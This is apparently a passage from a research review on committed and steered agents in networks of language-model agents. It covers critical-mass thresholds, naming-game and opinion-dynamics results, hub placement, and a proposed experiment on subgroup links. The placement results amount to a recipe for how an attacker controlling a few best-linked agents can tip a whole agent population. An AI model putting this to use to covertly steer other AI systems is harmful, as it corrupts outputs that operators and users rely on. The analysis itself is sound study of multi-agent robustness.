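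The thresholds may also depend on details of the prompt. Presenting each agent's description as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 runs that formed a convention from 90% to zero.

Bin Tareaf also follows one run in detail. Six committed agents, 25% of the population, faced 18 other Qwen3 32B agents that had agreed on a different name. After 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent, everyone had adopted the committed agents' name. Bin Tareaf chose this run as an illustration because it ended in a complete switch, so it doesn't show how often six committed agents succeed.

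### Fixed opinions among neutral agents

Committed agents can also shift opinions that vary by degree. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* placed up to ten zealots among 50 Llama 3.2 agents on a fully linked network. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The zealots stayed at +2, and the neutral agents started at −1, 0 or 1. In each of ten rounds, every neutral agent read the opinions and reasons of the other 49 and could change its own opinion by at most one step.

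The paper compares these agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a numerical baseline in which a neutral agent's new opinion is half its starting opinion plus half the average of everyone else's current opinions. The paper reports much larger shifts with the language model than in the baseline and concludes that exchanging text amplifies a minority's influence.

That conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. Because its neutral agents always give half the weight to their starting opinion, ten zealots can never bring them close to +2. A simpler comparison drops this anchor and lets every neutral agent adopt the average of the other 49. With z zealots, the gap between the neutral agents' average and +2 then shrinks by a fraction z/49 each round. After ten rounds, the average has risen from zero to

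2 − 2(1 − z/49)¹⁰.

The table compares these values with the average shifts in the paper, which come from 15 runs for each combination of topic and number of zealots.

| Zealots | Paper's baseline | Plain averaging | AI safety rules | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
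| 4 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

Without any zealots, the language-model agents drifted toward +2 on vaccines, immigration and climate, but not noticeably on AI safety rules. When zealots were added, the agents moved more than plain averaging predicts on vaccines and immigration, about as much on climate, and less on AI safety rules. The zealots clearly had an effect, but the results don't show that language-model agents are easier to sway than agents that simply average.

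On AI safety rules, the first two zealots added 0.23 to the shift, the next two 0.43 and the next two 0.52. If the agents had simply averaged opinions, the first two would have had the largest effect. The agents may therefore have responded little to two zealots and disproportionately more to four or six, as in the threshold rules discussed earlier.

The experiment doesn't measure a critical mass, because the neutral agents started near the middle of the scale instead of agreeing on the opposite opinion. On three topics, the model also already drifted in the direction that all the zealots pushed. The results of Ashery and colleagues suggest that zealots at −2 would be less successful on those topics, and the paper proposes testing this as the natural next experiment.

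The paper also scores the similarity in meaning between the reasons that neutral agents and zealots gave in the final round. Similarity rose with the number of zealots. With ten zealots, it was highest on AI safety rules, the topic where opinions had moved least. Someone who read only the agents' text could therefore overestimate how much they agree.

It's less clear who adopted whose language. The zealots kept their opinion but rewrote their reasons every round, so they may have moved toward the neutral agents' wording too. Because the paper measures similarity only at the end, it can't show whether agents changed their language before their opinions.

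### Scripted agents and steered agents

In these experiments, the experimenter's program fixes the committed agents' answer. The same is true of the committed agents in Passaro and colleagues' study and the stubborn agents in Dhayalkar's. An agent can be a zealot in this sense even if it writes its own arguments.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tests committed agents, or persuaders, in networks of 18 to 42 agents. A persuader writes its own posts, but the simulation fixes its belief at one end of the scale. In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of the other agents moved noticeably toward a single persuader, depending on the model and network, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest. One likely reason is that agents with many contacts hear proportionally less from the persuader. When a second persuader argued the opposite, average opinions ended much closer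 to the model's default opinion.

Links between zealots have no effect because zealots never change their answers. Experiments with scripted agents therefore can't show whether internal links help a steered subgroup whose members can change theirs. A few experiments use steered agents that can still change their answers, but each was designed to answer a different question.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) prompted 16 of 20 agents to privately oppose a group norm, such as a return to the office. The other four supported it. The prompts also told the 16 that most people seemed to support the norm and that they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the 16 made neutral or supportive public statements. Without those two instructions, the figure was still 52% to 92%.

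YS then added a message that openly opposed the norm. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of the scenarios for GPT-4o, and in at most 26% for each of the other seven models. Giving 80% of the agents the same belief was therefore usually not enough to make it the group's public position. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents' private beliefs changed, because YS asked about those only before the discussion.

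Minegishi and colleagues pushed agents toward a label by filling their memories with it, but later messages could overwrite those memories. In the runs they show, even the group whose label eventually won partly gave it up at first. Longer memories helped the larger model. With two labels, the largest Gemma 4 model beat the smallest in 73% of runs when agents remembered six labels, and in 88% when they remembered 40. But the competing groups were always equal in size, so the experiment doesn't show how small a group can be and still win.

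Other ways of steering agents have been tested even less in groups. *Contagion Networks* (2026) gave two of its three agents prompts favouring different styles of answer, which is too few agents to study a subgroup. Brockers and colleagues tested their further-trained agents only in pairs. The activation steering in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* didn't push agents toward a particular answer.

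None of these experiments measures how the size of a steered but movable subgroup affects how often the whole population adopts its answer. None varies the links within such a subgroup either.

The naming game suggests that the difference between scripted and steered agents could be large. Suppose the pushed agents start on "yes" and always say "yes" when undecided, but hearing "no" twice in a row still converts them. Everyone else starts on "no" and has no bias. Solving the equations of the listener-only game numerically gives a critical mass of roughly 30%, about four times the 7.2% needed when the pushed agents never change. Most of the difference comes from pushed agents who convert to "no", and internal links could reduce those losses.

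## Where committed language-model agents sit in the network

On a fully linked network, every agent has the same position, so it can't matter which ones are committed. Passaro and colleagues were the first to measure the critical mass for language-model agents on networks where some agents have far more links than others.

### From four models to 10,000 agents

Querying a language model at every step would be far too expensive for populations of this size, so Passaro and colleagues avoid this by using a task with a limited number of situations. Their agents play the naming game with two names and remember their last five interactions. Each interaction is one of four combinations of the agent's choice and its partner's, so an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, including the shorter ones at the start of a run.

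An earlier study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, prompted Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 with all of these memories and recorded the probability that each model would output each name. A simulated agent looks up its memory in the resulting table and draws a name with the listed probability. Passaro and colleagues ran populations of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents this way. The names were eleven pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", from a benchmark of social stereotypes.

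This method assumes that an agent responds the same way wherever it sits in the network. Baumann and Starnini question this because their agents' responses changed with the number of contacts. The assumption is safer here because an agent in the naming game meets one partner at a time and isn't told how many it could meet.

Passaro and colleagues used a complete network and three sparse ones. In the regular network, every agent has four links. In the network with strong hubs, the average number of links is 8.6. Half of the agents have four or five, but the best-linked 2.5% average 55. In the network with weak hubs, every agent has at least four links and few have many more, so the average is only 4.8.

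### Speed, and the exception of Llama

GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4 populations usually reached consensus fastest on the complete network, followed by the network with strong hubs, the one with weak hubs and the regular one. QwQ populations of 10,000 agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on the regular network as on the complete one, depending on the word pair. When each agent had 16 links instead of four, none took more than 1.8 times as long.

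Llama didn't follow this order. For three word pairs the network made no measurable difference to the speed, and for three others the order was reversed. For two more pairs, "young"/"old" and "more"/"less", populations never reached consensus in complete networks of 1,000 or more agents, but every "young"/"old" population reached it on the regular network and the one with weak hubs.

To find out why, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every interaction, so that each agent kept the same number of links but had no lasting neighbours. The "young"/"old" populations then never reached consensus, which shows that agreement between lasting neighbours had made it possible. Among the pairs that reached consensus both with and without reshuffling, reshuffling usually sped it up, by 14% at the median and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. Lasting neighbours can therefore sustain a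 local answer when the rest of the population favours another, and internal links might do the same for a steered subgroup.

### What committed agents gain from hubs

To measure the critical mass, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one name and committed some of them to the other. On the two networks with hubs, they committed the best-linked agents, the least-linked ones or a random selection. Each critical mass in the table is a median over all models, word pairs and directions. The last column gives the share of all link ends that this many committed agents hold, estimated from the networks' degree distributions.

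| Network | Committed agents | Critical mass | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hubs | Best-linked | 2.6% | 16.3% |
| Strong hubs | Random | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Strong hubs | Least-linked | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Weak hubs | Best-linked | 6.4% | 12.6% |
| Weak hubs | Random | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Weak hubs | Least-linked | 15.4% | 12.9% |

In networks with strong hubs, an attacker who controls the best-linked agents needs about a sixth as many agents as one who controls random agents. But the share of link ends the committed agents must hold is almost the same for all three placements, probably because these simulations draw a random link and let the agents at both ends interact. The chance that an agent's next partner is committed is then roughly the committed agents' share of link ends, however many agents hold them.

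The number of links each committed agent has is therefore enough to explain the advantage of hubs in the typical case, without any added effect from links among the committed agents. The study never varied those internal links separately. Moving 260 committed agents from random positions to the hubs raises the number of links among them from about 30 to about 1,150, but it also raises their average degree from 8.6 to about 54.

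The results varied widely between word pairs, which the medians don't show. In 15 cases, all with Llama, the established name collapsed without any committed agents. This happened to populations that started on "short" instead of "tall" on every network, and to populations that started on "her" instead of "his" on every network except the complete one. In 27 other cases, at least 95% of the agents had to be committed, and in seven of these, all of them did. Most of the 27 involved three QwQ pairs. For "young" and "old", overturning one name on the complete network took 99.2% of the agents, while overturning the other took 0.3%. When a model's preference is this strong, the positions of the committed agents make little difference.

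The type of network also matters when the committed agents are chosen at random. The figures below are medians for overturning the name that the population prefers on the complete network.

| Model | Regular, four links each | Weak hubs | Strong hubs | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
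| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 are easier to tip on sparse networks, as naming-game theory predicts, and so is QwQ, but in the opposite direction. Llama is harder to tip on them. Differences in degree can't explain why the regular and complete networks give different results, because all agents within each network have the same number of links. According to the equations of Passaro and colleagues, the two networks would behave identically if their links were constantly reshuffled. The difference must therefore come from agents keeping the same neighbours, which helps the committed agents with some models and hinders them with others.

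### A minority that holds out for only one answer

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, studied a minority that can be persuaded, unlike the committed agents in Passaro and colleagues' experiments. They first measured how a single Gemini 1.5 Flash agent responds to pressure. They gave the agent its previous answer and the percentage of its peers that disagreed, then asked for a final yes or no. The agent's chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve, and the level of disagreement at which that chance reached one half depended on the question and the starting answer.

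The network runs used the question "Is your feeling toward green energy positive because of its financial benefits?" An agent on "yes" switched half the time when 55% of its peers disagreed, whereas an agent on "no" held out until 95% did. Each of the ten networks had 100 agents, with a random 20% starting on one answer and the rest on the other. Each combination ran ten times for up to 25 rounds. In eight of the networks, every agent had 19 contacts, arranged to maximize or minimize a property such as clustering.

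When the minority said "yes", all ten networks reached consensus in every run, within about five rounds. When the minority said "no", the outcome depended on the network. A lattice, where agents are linked to those nearby, always reached consensus, in 4.8 rounds on average. The complete network and the most clustered one never did. Two networks that depend on a few go-betweens reached consensus in 40% and 50% of runs.

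The two switching thresholds explain this asymmetry. When the minority holds "yes", its agents see about 80% disagreement, well above the 55% at which they tend to switch, while the majority sees only 20% and stays on "no". The minority switches before the arrangement of links can matter. When the minority holds "no", its agents also see about 80% disagreement, but this is below their 95% threshold. The majority sees 20%, below its 55% threshold, so neither side is likely to switch.

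On the complete network, every agent sees nearly the same percentages, and the deadlock lasts. When each agent has 19 contacts, the percentages vary by chance. About 8% of the agents on "no" have at most one ally among their contacts, so they are at or near their threshold for switching. When they switch, their neighbours on "no" lose an ally and can switch in turn, which can eventually eliminate the minority. This fits Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's view that the lattice helps to remove the minority. In the most clustered network, agents form tight groups that each behave much like a small complete network, so the deadlock returns.

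(In discussing these runs, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe "yes" to "no" as the harder switch. Their measured thresholds for this question show the opposite, and only the measured order fits the results.)

The minority's internal links were left to chance, but the thresholds suggest that arranging them would have protected it. If every agent on "no" had three or four contacts who were also on "no" among its 19, almost none would face enough pressure to switch. The minority still wouldn't win, because an agent on "yes" needs about 11 contacts on "no" before it is likely to switch. The result would be a stalemate, as with the majority rule.

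The share of agreeing contacts an agent needs to keep its answer depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini typically switched when 40% to 50% of its contacts disagreed, so each agent in a minority would need roughly half of its contacts to share its answer.

### The network sets the speed, the model the destination

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange whole paragraphs. In each of 80 rounds, 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents read their neighbours' latest statements on a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism and wrote new ones. Another language model scored each statement from "against" to "for". Most of the networks were random, with varying density, and the rest were complete networks and rings.

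The agents usually came to agree, and did so faster on denser networks. In models where agents average their neighbours' opinions, the number of rounds in which disagreement halves is

ln 2 / (−ln|λ₂|),

where λ₂ is a number calculated from the links and from the weight each agent gives to its own opinion. The closer its size is to one, the slower the agreement. If it is 0.8, disagreement halves about every three rounds, and if it is 0.9, about every seven. The measured times followed this formula closely. The prompts helped, though, because they told each agent how much weight to give to others, for example 20% or 40%. Without these figures, the agents' final opinions were about twice as spread out.

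The same averaging models predicted whether the agents' final shared opinion would be for, neutral or against with 32% accuracy, no better than guessing. Agents discussing Bitcoin tended to end up against it even if most had started in favour, and those discussing veganism tended to end up in favour even if most had started against.

These two results are compatible. Suppose each agent averages the opinions around it and then adds the same small amount b, the model's own drift. The difference between any two agents doesn't depend on b, because both add it. The links therefore determine how fast the differences disappear, and b moves the whole group toward one end of the scale.

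This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Dhayalkar, who found that connectivity explained almost none of the variation in final average credence. That average measures where a population ends up, not how quickly it got there or how many committed agents would overturn it. Passaro and colleagues also found that the network rarely changes which name wins. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same name won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents, for example, "she" won every run against "he" on the complete network, but "he" won 95% of runs on the regular one.

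The tasks also differ. Dhayalkar's agents shared a drift on each claim, whereas agents in the naming game gain from matching their partner. That incentive favours agreement on either name, and committed agents can exploit it. Dhayalkar also varied the connectivity of the whole network, not the positions of the stubborn agents. Overall connectivity can be irrelevant to the outcome even if which agents are hubs matters a great deal.

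### Two experiments that come close

A better test of internal links would change the clustering while keeping every agent's degree fixed. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) ran nearly that test in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They gave 12% of 30 Qwen2.5 3B agents the belief that it would be 36°C in Boston the next day. The other agents were undecided and could adopt the belief but not drop it. An agent's chance of adopting it rose steeply once enough of its neighbours believed it, as under a threshold rule.

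The belief reached 67% of the population on average in a ring where each agent was linked to its six nearest neighbours, compared with 43% in randomly rewired networks with the same average degree. Mistral 7B agents showed a smaller difference, with 83% in the ring and 65% in the rewired networks. In a clustered network, a new believer and the agent that persuaded it often share neighbours, so those neighbours hear the belief from both.

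Banerjee and Moghaddas chose a claim that spreads in some runs and fails in others, where the network can affect the outcome most. They also changed links throughout the population, not just among the first believers, whom they placed at random. The experiment therefore shows that clustering can help an answer spread, but not that a minority gains from links among its own members.

Cau and colleagues varied the links within and between two camps of agents that could change their answers, but this also changed how many links each agent had. In the network where all links ran between the camps, the 10 minority agents averaged nine times as many links as the majority agents. The minority's success with Llama may have come from these extra links as well as from the contact between camps.

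These runs weakly suggest that allies help an agent resist persuasion. When Gemma agents knew how their neighbours' opinions were distributed, they rarely moved toward an opponent if most of their neighbours were on their own side, but usually did if most were on the opponent's side.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the number of links among steered agents while keeping those agents' total number of links fixed. Model I did this in the voter model, but Model II changed both numbers at once. An experiment with language-model agents could use four networks to separate the effects of the two numbers.

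Take 1,000 agents, of which 100 are steered toward "yes". Every unsteered agent has ten links in all four networks, so differences in the number of contacts can't affect how these agents respond. Only the steered agents' links change:

| Network | Internal links per steered agent | Cross links per steered agent | Degree of steered agents | Steered share of all link ends | Steered share of outsiders' contacts |
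|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Swapped | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Added cross links | 1 | 13 | 14 | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Added internal links | 5 | 9 | 14 | 13.5% | 10.0% |

Comparing the baseline with the swapped network shows the effect of internal links at a fixed degree. Comparing the baseline with the network that has added cross links shows the effect of degree at a fixed number of internal links. The fourth network adds internal links without removing cross links, which is probably what most people mean by a better-connected subgroup.

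Each network should be run with movable steered agents and again with scripted ones that always say "yes". In every run the steered agents start on "yes" and the others on "no". The theories then predict the following, with v = 0.01 for the biased agents:

| Network | Movable, voter model: "yes" wins | Movable, majority rule | Scripted, voter model: time to consensus | Scripted, threshold of three: outsiders who can switch at once |
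|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.21 | "Yes" dies out | 1 | 7% |
| Swapped | 0.21 | Deadlock | about 1.7 | 1.5% |
| Added cross links | 0.32 | "Yes" dies out | about 0.7 | 17% |
| Added internal links | 0.32 | "Yes" dies out | 1 | 7% |

The probabilities in the first column come from the push formula, in which only the steered agents' share of link ends matters.

Under a majority rule, a steered agent keeps "yes" if at least half of its contacts agree with it. Only the swapped network guarantees this, because five of each steered agent's ten contacts are also steered. In the network with added internal links, the share is five of fourteen, which isn't enough unless steering has reduced the support an agent needs to about a third of its contacts. In that case, this network should also end in deadlock. An outsider needs six steered contacts to switch to "yes" and has about one on average,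 so "yes" is unlikely to spread in any of the four networks.

Scripted agents win in the voter model on any network, so the third column gives the time they take relative to the baseline. The last column assumes that an outsider switches when three of its ten contacts say "yes", and counts the outsiders who would have enough steered contacts to switch if the cross links were random. Both columns depend only on cross links, so replacing cross links with internal ones hurts the subgroup, while adding internal links has no effect.

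The naming game predicts the same order for scripted agents. In its listener-only version, they must supply 7.2% of what agents hear to overturn the established answer on a complete network, and somewhat less on a sparse one. The established answer should fall where they supply 10% or 14.4%, but in the swapped network they supply only 5.6% and could easily fail. For movable agents, all four networks are well below the critical mass, roughly estimated at 30%. Internal links would slow the subgroup's loss of members, but it would take a simulation to tell whether those links could save its answer.

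Experimenters should first measure the agents' shared drift toward one answer, since a strong drift would hide any effect of how the agents are linked. They should also run each network with the two answers swapped, because a minority may hold out for one answer but not the other.

The scripted runs provide a check on whether agents respond only to their neighbours' answers. If they do, links between scripted agents should have no effect. If adding such links does change the outcome, one possible reason is that scripted agents who write their own arguments improve them by reading one another's. Fixing their messages as well as their answers would test this.

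The experiment is feasible at a smaller scale. The voter-model probabilities stay about the same with 100 agents, 10 of them steered with a bias of 0.1. Distinguishing a probability of 0.21 from one of 0.32 takes roughly 250 runs per network. At about 80 sweeps per run, the four networks would need about eight million short queries in total. Far fewer would be needed if a table of measured responses replaced the live model, as in the simulations of Passaro and colleagues.

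The runs should record the steered agents' answers in every sweep, as well as the final result. In the swapped network, these answers would show whether internal links keep these agents on "yes" for longer, even if the subgroup wins no more often.
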